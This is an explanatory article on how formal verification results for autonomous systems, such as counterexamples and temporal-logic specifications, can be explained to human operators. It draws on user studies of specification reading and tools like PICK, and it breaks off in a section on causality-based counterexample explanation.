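# Explaining formal verification results to the operators of autonomous systems

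## What a verification result contains and what an operator needs from it

Formal verification checks mathematically whether a model of a system satisfies a precisely stated requirement. Engineers now apply it to autonomous systems, which *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi et al., 2020) defines as systems that make their own decisions and act on them without human supervision or control. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari et al., 2024) points out that self-driving cars, drones and mobile robots meet too many different situations to test every one. A verifier, the program that does the checking, covers every behaviour of the model and returns a verdict with evidence for it.

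Full autonomy is still rare, so a person usually has to act on the verification result. This operator approves, supervises or overrides the machine, and seldom has training in formal methods. Verification can also continue after the system is deployed. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, describe a long-running project with mobile robots in offices and care homes, whose control software repeated the checks as the map of the building changed. An engineer is unlikely to be available to interpret each of those results.

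### A warehouse with nine cells

*Counterexamples for Robotic Planning Explained in Structured Language* (Feng, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2018) uses a warehouse small enough to memorize, with north at the top.

| West | Middle | East |
|---|---|---|
| 1: charging station | 2 | 3: delivery area |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 8: pick-up area | 9: human zone |

The robot starts at the charging station, collects parts in cell 8 and takes them to cell 3. It can move one cell north, south, east or west, or stop. If it enters the human zone, it stops there. The pick-up area borders the human zone, so the robot cannot do its job without coming close to people. The probability that it enters the human zone must be at most 0.3.

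### What goes into a verifier

A verifier needs a model, a specification and a set of assumptions.

The model lists the states the system can be in, the actions available in each state, and the states each action can lead to. For the warehouse, Feng and colleagues use a Markov decision process (MDP), in which each action leads to next states with known probabilities. An MDP is a tuple (S, s̄, Act, P, L). S is the set of states, here one per cell, s̄ is the starting state, and Act is the set of actions. P(s, a, s′) is the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. L attaches labels such as "in charging station" to states so that a requirement can refer to them. When the robot tries to move east from cell 1, it reaches cell 2 with probability 0.9 and ends up in cell 4 with probability 0.1, for instance because its perception is unreliable.

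The MDP leaves open whether the robot will try to go east or south from cell 1. A policy is a rule that settles this by fixing which action the system takes in each state. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) also allows policies that depend on the path so far or choose at random, but policies with one fixed action per state are enough to find the highest or lowest probability of ever reaching a given place.

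The specification is the requirement written in a formal language. For rules about time that language is often linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds a few operators to ordinary "and", "or" and "not" (¬). Three of them carry most of the weight:

- **Always**, □ ¬human: at every moment of the run, the robot is outside the human zone.
- **Eventually**, ◇ delivery: at some moment, now or later, the robot is in the delivery area.
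- **Until**, ¬delivery U pickup: the robot does reach the pick-up area, and it stays out of the delivery area up to that moment.

Many tools write G for □ and F for ◇. In these formulas, "eventually" is looser than in everyday English. It sets no deadline, so a robot satisfies the formula however late it delivers its parts. "Until" is stricter, because the awaited event must happen, whereas someone who says "wait here until I call" may never call. Where deadlines matter, engineers can use formulas with a step limit, or signal temporal logic (STL), which adds measured quantities and time limits.

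Temporal operators can also be nested. □◇p means that p holds infinitely often, and □(p → ◇q) means that whenever p holds, q eventually holds.

The warehouse rule also needs a probability, and in the notation of Kwiatkowska and colleagues it is written P≤0.3 [◇ human]. By their definition, the MDP satisfies this formula only if the probability of reaching the human zone is at most 0.3 under *every* policy. A verdict of "violated" therefore means that at least one policy breaks the rule, though others may keep it. Finding a policy that keeps the rule is a separate task, called synthesis. An operator who reads "violated" as "the robot cannot do this job safely" is mistaking a verification result for a failed synthesis.

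Assumptions cover whatever the system does not control. Some sit inside the model, like the figure of 0.9 for a successful move. Others sit inside the specification. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, describe a robot in a building with six regions that must visit region 5 again and again, and must eventually go to region 0 whenever it receives a PARK signal. Their formula is

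□◇¬park → (□◇region5 ∧ □(park → ◇region0)).

The main arrow separates the assumption on its left, that the PARK signal keeps turning off, from the requirement on its right.

### What comes out

If the answer is yes, the certificate (the machine-checkable evidence behind a verdict) is a proof that no behaviour of the model breaks the requirement. These proofs are long and usually written by a program. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes CopilotVerifier, a tool for checking C code that relies mostly on queries to an automatic constraint solver. Human auditors have to accept this evidence but find the queries hard to analyse, so the developers added a setting that attaches a plain description to each step of the proof. One such description, about a stream value being equal to the matching value in a C ring buffer, helps an auditor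 who knows the code but would not help a warehouse supervisor.

If the answer is no, the certificate is a counterexample, which is a behaviour or set of behaviours of the model that breaks the requirement. Its form depends on the requirement. A single finite path, in which the robot moves from one place to another and something bad happens at the end, is enough to refute an "always" rule. Untrained readers come closest to following this form, because it is a sequence of events that ends with the failure.

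No finite path can refute an "eventually" rule, because the required event might still happen later, as *Causality for General LTL-definable Properties* (2019) explains. A counterexample therefore has to be infinite. Moshe Vardi and Pierre Wolper proved that every finite model that violates an LTL formula has a counterexample in the shape of a lasso, a stem that leads into a loop that repeats for ever. *A Short Counterexample Property for Safety and Liveness Verification* (2016) builds on this result. In a small example from Wongpiromsarn and colleagues, the six-region robot moves between regions 0 and 1 for ever, with the PARK signal on in region 0 and off in region 1, and never reaches region 5. The robot does nothing wrong at any single step, so an operator looking for the bad step will not find one. In software verification, the loop may not come as a list of steps. *SV-LIB 1.0* (2025),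 an exchange format for verification tasks, records it through logical annotations and a mathematical argument that the program keeps returning to the same point.

A counterexample to a probabilistic rule may need more than one path. Suppose that three routes lead the warehouse robot into the human zone, with probabilities 0.15, 0.10 and 0.08. Each is well under the limit of 0.3, but together they total 0.33 and break the rule. The counterexample is the whole set of routes, so showing an operator only one would be misleading. Such sets can be enormous, and Feng and colleagues cite a bound that is doubly exponential in the size of the problem. The alternative is a critical subsystem, a fragment of the MDP in which the probability already exceeds the limit. Feng and colleagues judge even a critical subsystem with a modest number of states hard to interpret, and for the warehouse they replace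 it with a few sentences.

Synthesis can also show that no plan satisfies the request. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues give an example from the handbooks for Singapore's driving tests. One handbook requires drivers to leave a one-metre gap when passing a parked vehicle, and another prohibits crossing a solid double white line. If a vehicle is badly parked beside such a line and the lane is too narrow, an autonomous car may have no lawful way past. Because there is no failing path to show, the useful evidence is the smallest set of requirements that conflict.

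Finally, a verifier may return no verdict. Some models have infinitely many states, and a search through them may never finish. The correct output is then "undecided", which an operator should not read as a weaker form of "satisfied".

### What "satisfied" leaves open

Formal guarantees concern the model and not the actual system, as Wongpiromsarn and colleagues stress. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, put the missing link into a formula:

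(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G).

Here m is the model, x is the data that went into it, w is the real machine, e is the machine's surroundings, and u is all four together. The formula means that if the model meets the abstract guarantee Ĝ and the assumptions A hold, then the real machine in its real surroundings meets the guarantee G. If an assumption fails, the machine may still be safe, but the proof no longer gives a reason to think so.

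The warehouse verdict assumes that the robot starts in cell 1 and that one move in ten fails. If a dirty sensor raises the error rate to three in ten, the verdict no longer applies. The model also contains no people. Its labels describe only the robot's position, and "human zone" is the name of a cell, so the result does not cover a worker walking into cell 5.

The six-region robot's specification has a worse gap. If an operator switches the PARK signal on and leaves it on, as a worried one would, the assumption to the left of the arrow is false, so the whole formula counts as satisfied whatever the robot does, even if it never parks.

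Such conditions are hard to find in published work. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on control, verification and run-time assurance published from 2014 to 2024. Of the assumption labels, 53.8 per cent concerned modelling and only 8.5 per cent sensing and perception. Many safety guarantees held only from a declared set of starting states. The survey counts written assumptions, which may differ from those the proofs rely on, and some sensing conditions may be included in larger models. Assumptions about human behaviour were also rare, but this shows little because the survey excluded research on human interaction. Still, an operator would expect a robot to go wrong in its sensors and perception, where the written guarantees give the least detail.

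Nobody can write down every condition in advance. Leahy and colleagues use the term "unknown unknowns" for features of the environment that the designers did not anticipate and so could not model. They want future systems to detect when their own verification no longer applies and to alert their users.

Even if the model is accurate and the verdict is true, the system may still be unsuitable. Verification checks whether the system meets the specification, and validation checks whether the specification captures what people want. Under the warehouse rule, a verifier would pass a robot that enters the human zone in three runs out of ten. It would also pass one that never leaves the charging station, because the rule does not require deliveries. The people who work in the warehouse should judge whether either robot is acceptable.

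*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes that most verification efforts, whatever the technique, need a specification that reflects the requirements. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) proposes checking the specification against the requirements by translating verified properties into natural language for people without a formal background. The paper gives the example that the agent will eventually *believe* that it has reached the goal location. A translation that left out "believe" would mean that the robot will arrive, which nobody has proved. Experiments are needed to find out whether people can catch such differences by reading the specification.

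### What the operator has to do with it

An operator needs an explanation when approving a plan, when supervising it, and when reviewing it afterwards. The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a research body for regulators and industry, draws a similar division in *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report on explaining the outputs of algorithms under European law. Before a decision, the person must choose a course of action fairly quickly. During operation, the person needs only the critical information that shows whether the system is working correctly. Afterwards, there is more time to study details. CERRE reasoned from legal and practical requirements and did not measure how long people took. Its report is not about verification results, but the ordering seems right for them too.

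How much an operator already knows when a warning arrives depends on the system's degree of autonomy. On the scale that Fisher and colleagues use, the operator of a partially autonomous system must watch it and be ready to intervene immediately. With conditional autonomy, the operator may look away but must respond to the system's requests. A warning to an operator who has been looking away has to include where the robot is and what it was doing, which an operator who was watching can see.

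Someone reviewing an event afterwards will want to know why the system acted as it did. Fisher and colleagues contrast a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit stored with one that speeds because it calculated that this was the only way to avoid an accident. A record of positions and speeds could look the same for both, but the first car needs its data corrected, while the second may need its rules reviewed.

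Human-factors researchers have a standard vocabulary for what an operator must know. Mica Endsley's 1995 account of situation awareness, which *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems* (2024) sets out, has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. Later writers matched explanations to these levels, with some disagreement about the lowest. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) has the explanation at that level describe the current state of the world. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024), which deals with users of self-driving vehicles, has it describe the decision that the system took.

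In the warehouse example, perceiving means knowing that the plan breaks the human-zone rule. Comprehending means knowing which part of the route carries the risk and why the total risk exceeds 0.3. Predicting means being able to tell how a different route or a worse sensor would change the danger. A bare verdict supports only perception. The full certificate contains much of the material for comprehension, but in a form the operator cannot use, and it leaves most of the prediction to the operator. However, *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) reports that operators sometimes make bad decisions even when their situation awareness is excellent.

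An engineer who is debugging wants something else from the same result. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe an autonomous car with three sensible components: a planner that drew the path, a safety system that braked when the car strayed from the path near an obstacle, and a steering controller that limited how fast the wheels could turn at low speed. When the car began a tight turn towards a concrete barrier at low speed, it could not follow its path. The safety system braked, the lower speed tightened the steering limit, and the car could get stuck, stuttering in the middle of an intersection. The analysis traced the fault to a few parameters that shaped the planned paths.

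The engineer needs those parameters and every state and transition leading to them, and has time to change one and run the verifier again. Someone supervising the car needs to know that it may fail to complete a tight turn from low speed, how to recognise when this is starting, and whether to take over. CERRE observes that most research on explaining algorithms has served data scientists, with techniques that require a strong background in mathematics or computer science. Counterexamples have likewise served as diagnostic material for people who can repair the model. Operators can approve or refuse the plan, stop the machine or take control, and they need the facts that bear on those choices, including any assumption they could see fail from the warehouse floor.

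## Whether people can check a specification by reading it

The simplest way to explain a verification result would be to show the operator the specification. An operator who could read the rules behind a "satisfied" verdict could also judge whether they were the right rules. Researchers often give this reason for recommending temporal logic for autonomous systems, and they call specifications written in it "interpretable" or "transparent".

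Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, looked for evidence that people can interpret formal specifications. They searched an academic database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic together with "interpretable", "explainable" or "transparency", and found 25 that claimed people could. Three cited social-science research to support the claim. None of the 25 used that research to design a method, and none had anyone but its own authors interpret a specification. A single search will have missed some papers, but it is unlikely to have missed a large body of experiments.

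Siu and colleagues suspect that "interpretable" usually means that every number and symbol in the formula stands for something, unlike the weights in a neural network, and that the formula is fairly short. They quote an example from the literature:

(φ₁ ∧ φ₂) ∨ (¬φ₁ ∧ φ₃), where φ₁ = G[470,491](z < 1.69), φ₂ = G[473,490](v_y ≥ 3.31) and φ₃ = F[473,491](y < 10.54).

Here ∧ is "and", ∨ is "or", and the brackets after G and F give a time window. In English, either z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491 and v_y stays at 3.31 or more from 473 to 490, or z does not stay below 1.69 and y drops below 10.54 at some moment from 473 to 491. Each part is now clear, but it is still hard to say what the machine may do.

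Older studies of Z, a formal language for describing software, gave some reason to doubt that people can check a specification by reading it. According to Siu and colleagues, R. Vinter and co-workers tested computer scientists trained in Z during the 1990s and found that they often reasoned about it as if it were ordinary language. One habit was matching bias, in which readers treat a case as relevant because it shares words with a rule, even if the rule does not apply. When a specification mentioned real things, readers also reasoned from what they knew about those things. Years of experience predicted accuracy best. Short courses helped people to read the notation but not to interpret it correctly.

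In 2014, A. Bollin and D. Rauner-Reithmayer reported better results from students taking a class on specification. The students were right 89 per cent of the time about symbols, 79 per cent about logical implications and 63 per cent about incomplete operations. Recognising a symbol is the easiest of these tasks and the least useful for judging a robot. Everyone in both sets of studies had some training in formal methods, which most operators lack.

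### The capture-the-flag experiment

Siu and colleagues therefore tested 62 adults, most of them without such training. They recruited volunteers from the general public and, to include some experts, from formal-methods research groups. Each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. Each case paired a small capture-the-flag grid with an STL specification that limited how the blue team could move. To win, blue had to reach the flag and bring it home while avoiding any red agents, which never moved.

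Participants chose between three answers:

- The specification is valid, because every plan that obeys it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can obey it.
- It is invalid, because a plan can obey it and still lose.

Before the test, participants learned the rules and the notation and practised with feedback. To encourage effort, the researchers paid them for each correct answer and gave a bonus for the best score.

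On average, participants got 13.6 of 30 right, or 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Picking one of the three answers at random would score about 33 per cent. However, half of the cases were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent while approving every specification that let blue lose. Overall accuracy does not show this bias. Signal detection analysis would, because it measures the ability to tell good cases from bad separately from a general tendency to answer "valid".

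The participants leaned towards answering "valid". They were right more often than wrong on valid specifications, by 0.82 standard deviations, and wrong more often than right on specifications that allowed blue to lose, by 1.12 standard deviations. Both effects are large by the usual conventions. Siu and colleagues connect this affirmation bias to older findings that people take longer to process negative information and prefer to leave things as they are. They also suggest a simpler mechanism, in which a reader stops after finding one plan that works.

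The nine-cell warehouse shows how a reader could miss a mistake in a specification. Suppose someone writes the delivery job as ◇pickup ∧ ◇delivery. A reader will probably think of a robot that goes from the charging station through cells 4 and 5 to the pick-up area in cell 8, then back through 5 and 2 to the delivery area in cell 3. This route satisfies the formula, but so does the route 1, 2, 3, 6, 5, 8, which the first route would not lead a reader to consider. On this second route, the robot visits the delivery area empty-handed and finishes at the pick-up area without having delivered the parts.

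For an operator, approving a bad specification is worse than rejecting a good one, because the robot is then put to work under the bad specification. Rejecting a good one delays the work and may lead to an argument with an engineer.

The experiment also tested whether presentation was the problem by showing participants each specification as a formula, as text or as a decision tree. The text version replaced each symbol with English words, put each condition on its own line and indented the nested ones. Participants tended to prefer the text, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols cannot be the whole difficulty. Because the text was translated symbol by symbol, the experiment doesn't show whether automatic translation into better English would help.

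The length and nesting of the specifications had no significant effect on accuracy either, although accuracy fell slightly as they increased. The specifications had 17 to 49 symbols, and Siu and colleagues consider them simple compared with what most mobile robots would need.

Familiarity with formal methods helped, but its correlation with the score was only 0.28. The 13 participants who rated themselves familiar were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong, though with so few people the study could have missed a modest difference. Among the other 49, confidence differed between right and wrong answers by 0.12 standard deviations, which is too small to help anyone decide whether to rely on a colleague's approval. Consulting an expert would therefore bring somewhat better answers, but the expert's confidence would not show which ones were wrong.

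### Asking people to show their work

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja, Siu and colleagues (2024) then tested a remedy borrowed from teaching. If readers stop after imagining one good plan, a tool could make them produce several plans or look for a bad one.

In the new game, a single blue agent had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player. The 55 participants each judged ten specifications as valid or invalid. One group only read the specification, while the other two had to draw routes before answering. To answer "valid" they drew three routes that obeyed the specification and won, and to answer "invalid" they drew one that obeyed it and lost, which amounts to finding a counterexample by hand. In one of these two groups, a program checked each route and rejected any that broke the specification.

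The researchers left four people who had thought aloud out of the comparison, along with eight who had given up.

| Condition | People left | Accuracy (mean ± SD) | Minutes (mean ± SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 13 | 62% ± 13% | 20 ± 9 |
| Drawing routes, no feedback | 15 | 66% ± 16% | 36 ± 11 |
| Drawing routes, with feedback | 15 | 67% ± 16% | 40 ± 11 |

All three groups did better than chance, and their accuracy did not differ significantly. Drawing routes roughly doubled the time. Part of that gap may come from the exclusion rule, which counted people as having given up if they averaged under one minute per question in the reading group but under two minutes in the other two. Even so, the drawing groups worked much longer with little or no visible gain in accuracy.

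The scores cannot be compared with the lower 45 per cent from the first experiment, because the cases were different and it is easier to guess correctly between two answers than among three.

Hurley and colleagues also examined the routes that people drew and found that, without feedback, 34 per cent broke the specification they were supposed to obey. When the specification was valid, right answers came with routes that obeyed it more often than wrong answers did, but when it was invalid, they did so less often. A person could draw three winning routes that obeyed an invalid specification and wrongly conclude that it was valid. Another could misunderstand the specification and correctly answer "invalid" because of a losing route that it forbade.

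The affirmation bias did not reappear as a significant effect, as a specification's validity did not predict whether people judged it correctly. This is weak evidence against the bias because the comparison had only about 430 answers, while the first experiment had 1,860. But it means that the size of the bias depends on the task or the sample in ways nobody has worked out.

### How large a gain the experiment could have missed

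"No significant difference" is easy to misread as "no difference". A standard formula gives the number of people that each group needs before an experiment can reliably detect a difference δ between two means:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation within a group, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. With a standard deviation of 15, detecting a gain of 5 points requires about 2 × 7.84 × 9 ≈ 141 people per group, but the experiment had between 13 and 15.

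By the same formula, a study with 15 people per group could reliably detect only a gain of about 15 points or more. The group that drew routes with feedback scored 5 points higher than the group that only read, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 6 points lower to 16 points higher. This gives reason to doubt a dramatic benefit from drawing routes, but the experiment cannot distinguish a useful benefit from none. The scoring also worked slightly against the feedback group, whose members could give up on a question and guess. The researchers marked all eight such guesses as wrong, while a guess in the reading group could count as right.

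Asking each participant more questions would also help. If everyone had the same 65 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, luck alone would spread scores on a ten-question test with a standard deviation of about 15 points, the value that Hurley and colleagues observed. Forty questions would halve this noise and, on the same simplifying assumption, reduce the requirement to about 36 people per group. In the capture-the-flag experiment, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 9 points, compared with the observed 20, so those participants did differ in how well they read specifications.

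The preprint also contains a numerical error. It reports the test comparing the three groups as F(2, 42) = 0.0804 with p = 0.453, but that F value would give p ≈ 0.92. A p value of 0.453 fits F ≈ 0.80, so the decimal point may be misplaced. The degrees of freedom imply 45 people, but only 43 remained after exclusions. Recalculating from the rounded means and standard deviations in the table above gives F ≈ 0.4 and p ≈ 0.66. In the abstract in the conference proceedings, Hurley and colleagues repeat the overall accuracy of 65 per cent and the lack of a significant difference, but give no F value. None of these possible results is close to significant, so the finding of no significant difference holds whichever is correct.

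### What people misread

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) catalogues the misconceptions that cause people to misread LTL, which neither experiment identified. Two of the team had attended a talk on robot planning where neither the speaker nor the audience noticed a mistake in the speaker's short introduction to LTL. The team then ran four rounds of surveys. The first, second and fourth rounds surveyed 90, 57 and 11 students in successive years of a university logic course, and the third surveyed 29 researchers who already knew LTL.

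Reading formulas was easier than writing them. When translating formulas into English, the students in the second and fourth rounds got 23 and 24 per cent wrong, and the researchers got 15 per cent wrong. When translating English into formulas, the students got 47 per cent wrong in both rounds, and the researchers got 28 per cent wrong.

Several misconceptions kept coming back, and each would matter to someone approving a robot:

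- **An imagined "always".** A formula with no temporal operator applies only to the first moment. The rule ¬human, without □ in front, is true of any robot that starts outside the human zone, wherever it goes next. Readers who supply the missing "always" see a safety rule that is not there.
- **A weak "until".** Half of the students in the second round and 9 of the 11 in the fourth took "until" in its everyday sense, in which the awaited event may never come.
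- **An exclusive "until".** Some readers assume that the first condition must stop when the second begins. In the slides of Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), *Eventually, Understanding*, the motor of a robot is on until it reaches its destination. In English this suggests that the motor then stops. The formula motor U destination allows it to keep running, which anyone about to walk up to the robot would want to know.

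One error caught researchers as well as students. Greenman and colleagues asked for a formula meaning that a red light is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first. A common wrong answer was

◇(red ∧ ○□¬red),

where ○ means "at the next moment". It seems to describe a light that comes on at some point and is never on again. Now take a light that is off, on, off, on, and then off for ever. At the second moment the light is on, but it will come on again, so the part in brackets is false. At the fourth moment the light is on and never comes on again, so the part in brackets is true. "Eventually" needs only one such moment, and the formula accepts a light that came on twice. All it requires is that there be a last time.

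People who make this mistake take "eventually" to mean the first time the light comes on. Twelve students in the second round, three in the fourth and several researchers made it, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper. A correct version is ◇red ∧ □(red → ○□¬red), which applies the condition to every moment when the light is on. The slides for *Little Tricky Logic* include a nearly correct version that omits the ○. Because "always" includes the present moment, that version requires the light to be off whenever it is on. It also requires the light to come on, so no behaviour can satisfy it.

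Participants in these surveys also judged whether a particular sequence of states satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers and found that people were right significantly more often than wrong in every comparison except one, which concerned sequences that broke the formula in a single round. This exception fits the affirmation bias, here in a group with training and on an easier task.

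Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024) collected over 3,000 further answers for *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. Students who had only read a textbook chapter gave wrong English descriptions of 48 per cent of formulas. At a symposium of specialists in temporal logic over finite sequences, respondents described 20 per cent wrongly and wrote 34 per cent of their own formulas incorrectly. The percentages are not strictly comparable, since the groups answered different questions. Still, if specialists make this many errors on one-line formulas, a warehouse supervisor is unlikely to be able to check a longer one reliably after a short briefing.

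### How far this applies to operators

Both STL experiments lasted one session, which Hurley and colleagues accept as a limitation because most evidence for active learning comes from courses that last a semester or more. Practice would probably help, and the Z studies found that years of experience helped most. But an employer who relied on practice would have to train every operator for a long time in a notation they would seldom use for anything else.

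The participants were also mostly novices in formal methods, which is a strength here because operators are too. But the participants lacked knowledge of the work. Someone who has run a warehouse for ten years might see at once that the rule allows a robot to arrive without its parts. No study described here tested such people, and this is the most important gap in the evidence. Knowledge of the work could also mislead, if Vinter's finding holds for temporal logic. An experienced supervisor may assume that the rule requires whatever a robot should sensibly do, even when it does not.

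The games were also abstract, because the researchers needed a simple goal so that each case had an objectively correct answer. Real intentions are vaguer, which should make the judgement harder, while real consequences might make people more careful. Operators also have some sense of how often the specifications they receive are sound, which the participants could not have had. Siu and colleagues rightly decline to predict performance in real deployments from their results.

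The best reply is that the task was one for a verifier, since a participant had to consider every behaviour a specification permitted before calling it valid. If the winning condition is precise enough to write down, as it was in both games, a program can do the check without anyone reading the specification. Hurley and colleagues used a precise goal as a stand-in for intentions that nobody can fully formalize, such as watching out for cyclists. Those intentions require human judgement, but a person need not consider every behaviour. An operator could instead judge particular behaviours that a program has selected. People with some training judge single behaviours fairly well. In the 2024 surveys, students who had studied temporal logic for planning misjudged 2 to 3 per cent of single sequences, the specialists 8 per cent, and the beginners 20 to 27 per cent.

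The results are therefore evidence against handing an operator the specification and treating a signature as validation. They provide less evidence about whether a specification can be useful alongside something else.

### Alternatives to plain reading

Siu and colleagues propose showing people several specifications and asking which is valid, so that they can't simply answer "yes". They also propose showing examples of permitted behaviour next to the specification, and reorganizing specifications into forms that are easier to understand. The text and tree formats were modest attempts at such reorganization and made no measurable difference.

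The first two proposals have since had a rough test. In *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026) built PICK, a tool for people who ask a language model to turn an English request into a formula. PICK obtains several candidate formulas and computes behaviours that some candidates permit and others forbid. The user then accepts or rejects each behaviour.

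In the warehouse, one candidate formula might be ◇pickup ∧ ◇delivery and another (¬delivery U pickup) ∧ ◇delivery. The tool could show a route on which the robot visits the delivery area first. The first formula permits this route and the second forbids it, so a user who rejects the route votes against the first formula without reading it. A candidate drops out after two votes against it and needs at least one vote in its favour to win. If every candidate drops out, the user learns that something is wrong with the request, the candidates or the judgements.

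In controlled studies, PICK significantly improved accuracy for two other kinds of formal language, text-matching patterns and access-control policies. For LTL, Prasad and colleagues report that novices did as well as participants with training. In the LTL study described in their slides, people with essentially no knowledge of LTL classified sequences of events and never had to read a formula. The candidate formulas came from answers to the misconception surveys. Participants needed a median of 8 to 13 classifications for sets of 3 to 9 candidates.

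These are the most encouraging results in this area, but matching trained participants is a modest standard if they resemble the students who wrote nearly half of their formulas incorrectly. The task also differs from the operator's. PICK helps people find the formula for a requirement they already have in mind, whereas an operator usually receives one finished specification and has to notice what is missing. The method might still work for operators. A program could show them a behaviour on which the real rule and a common misreading of it differ, such as the robot arriving with its motor running. Experiments with operators would have to test this.

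People also make mistakes when they judge examples. In early trials of PICK with text-matching patterns, a single contrary vote eliminated a candidate, and many participants eliminated every candidate, including the right one when there was one. Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *Choose, Don't Label* that people often make mistakes when they label examples for a program, and they propose multiple-choice questions instead. In the route-drawing experiment, examples that people invented themselves did not clearly help. Examples chosen by a program may help more because people tend to draw routes they already had in mind, while a program can choose routes that would change their answer.

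Research on training has so far produced a tool but little evidence that it works. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025), in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, describe a free online tutor in which each wrong answer corresponds to a known misconception, so a learner's errors can be diagnosed. By April 2025 about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23 per cent wrong, most often by assuming an "always" that the formula did not state. Prasad and colleagues report no controlled test of learning. The tutor also drills people in choosing formulas and judging single sequences, which differs considerably from judging everything that a specification permits.

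Hurley and colleagues would rather train people to look for problems. One of their participants imagined a robot that was trying to get caught, and asked whether the specification would stop it. They suggest testing lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, whose jobs involve looking for loopholes, but nobody has reported doing so.

Hurley and colleagues also suggest that a program could find edge cases automatically. STL can assign each behaviour a number, its robustness, that measures how far the behaviour is from breaking the rule. If the rule demands a gap of more than one metre from any person, a robot that never comes closer than 1.02 metres obeys it with a robustness of 0.02. The program would show examiners a varied set of behaviours that only just obey the specification. This proposal is untested, and an experiment should check whether examiners still overlook missing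 rules. Behaviours close to the limit of a written rule show whether that limit is in the right place, but they need not reveal a rule that nobody wrote. The robot that visits the delivery area empty-handed can drive through the middle of both areas with plenty of time to spare, so a search for behaviours that only just obey the specification would miss it.

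## Reducing a counterexample to a few sentences

Even engineers struggle to read counterexamples, although a counterexample should be the easiest part of a verification result to show an operator, because people judge single behaviours better than they judge specifications.

### Why raw counterexamples are hard to read

A verifier usually prints the complete state of the model at every step, including values unrelated to the failure. *Visual Analysis of Hyperproperties for Understanding Model Checking Results* (Horak, Coenen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a small controller that lets two computer processes take turns using a shared resource. The controller should treat them alike, but when both request the resource at the start, process 0 always goes first. The verifier's output for this failure was 140 lines long, and each line gave the value of one variable at one time step.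 According to Horak and colleagues, designers may copy such a listing into a table by hand before they can compare it with the rule.

With probabilistic rules, one simple fault can also produce many paths. Suppose a robot circles past the human zone and has a 1 per cent chance of entering it on each lap. Entering on lap 1 and entering on lap 2 are different paths, and each has a probability of 0.01 or less. If the limit is 0.3, the counterexample must include 36 of these paths, because 1 − 0.99³⁵ is about 0.297 and 1 − 0.99³⁶ is about 0.304. An operator who read all 36 would learn little except that the risk accumulates over the laps.

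### Fewer paths or a smaller model

Feng and colleagues review two older ways of shrinking such a counterexample. In 2009, T. Han and co-workers looked for the fewest paths whose total probability exceeds the limit. They turned this into a shortest-path problem by setting the length of each step to the negative logarithm of its probability. Adding lengths is then equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most probable path is the shortest. A program can collect paths, shortest first, until their total probability exceeds the limit. For the circling robot, this still gives 36 paths.

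In 2014, R. Wimmer and co-workers looked instead for the critical subsystem with the fewest states. In such a subsystem, the circling robot's laps become a single loop with an exit to the human zone. The smallest critical subsystem of the nine-cell warehouse consists of cells 1, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, with one action for each. A robot that follows those actions enters the human zone with a probability above 0.3, even if every path that leaves these cells counts as harmless. The subsystem is far more compact than a list of paths, but it is still a diagram of states, arrows and probabilities.

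### Marking the values that caused the failure

In *Explaining Counterexamples Using Causality* (2009), Beer, Ben-David and colleagues kept the whole trace and marked the values that caused the failure. They started from the counterfactual test, which goes back to David Hume and under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A.

The test gives the wrong answer when there is a backup. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so by the simple test Suzy's throw was not a cause. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl dealt with this by letting the test also imagine changes to other events. Suzy's throw is then a cause because, if Billy had not thrown, the bottle would have broken only if Suzy threw. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, points out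 that this seems to make Billy's throw a cause as well, unless the model also records whose rock arrived first. Whether an event counts as a cause therefore depends partly on which variables the modeller chose.

Beer and colleagues treat a trace as a table of true or false entries, with a row for each variable and a column for each time step. An entry is critical if changing it alone would remove the failure. An entry is a cause if changing some other entries would make it critical while leaving the failure in place. The entry and the others that are changed must all have values that count against the rule.

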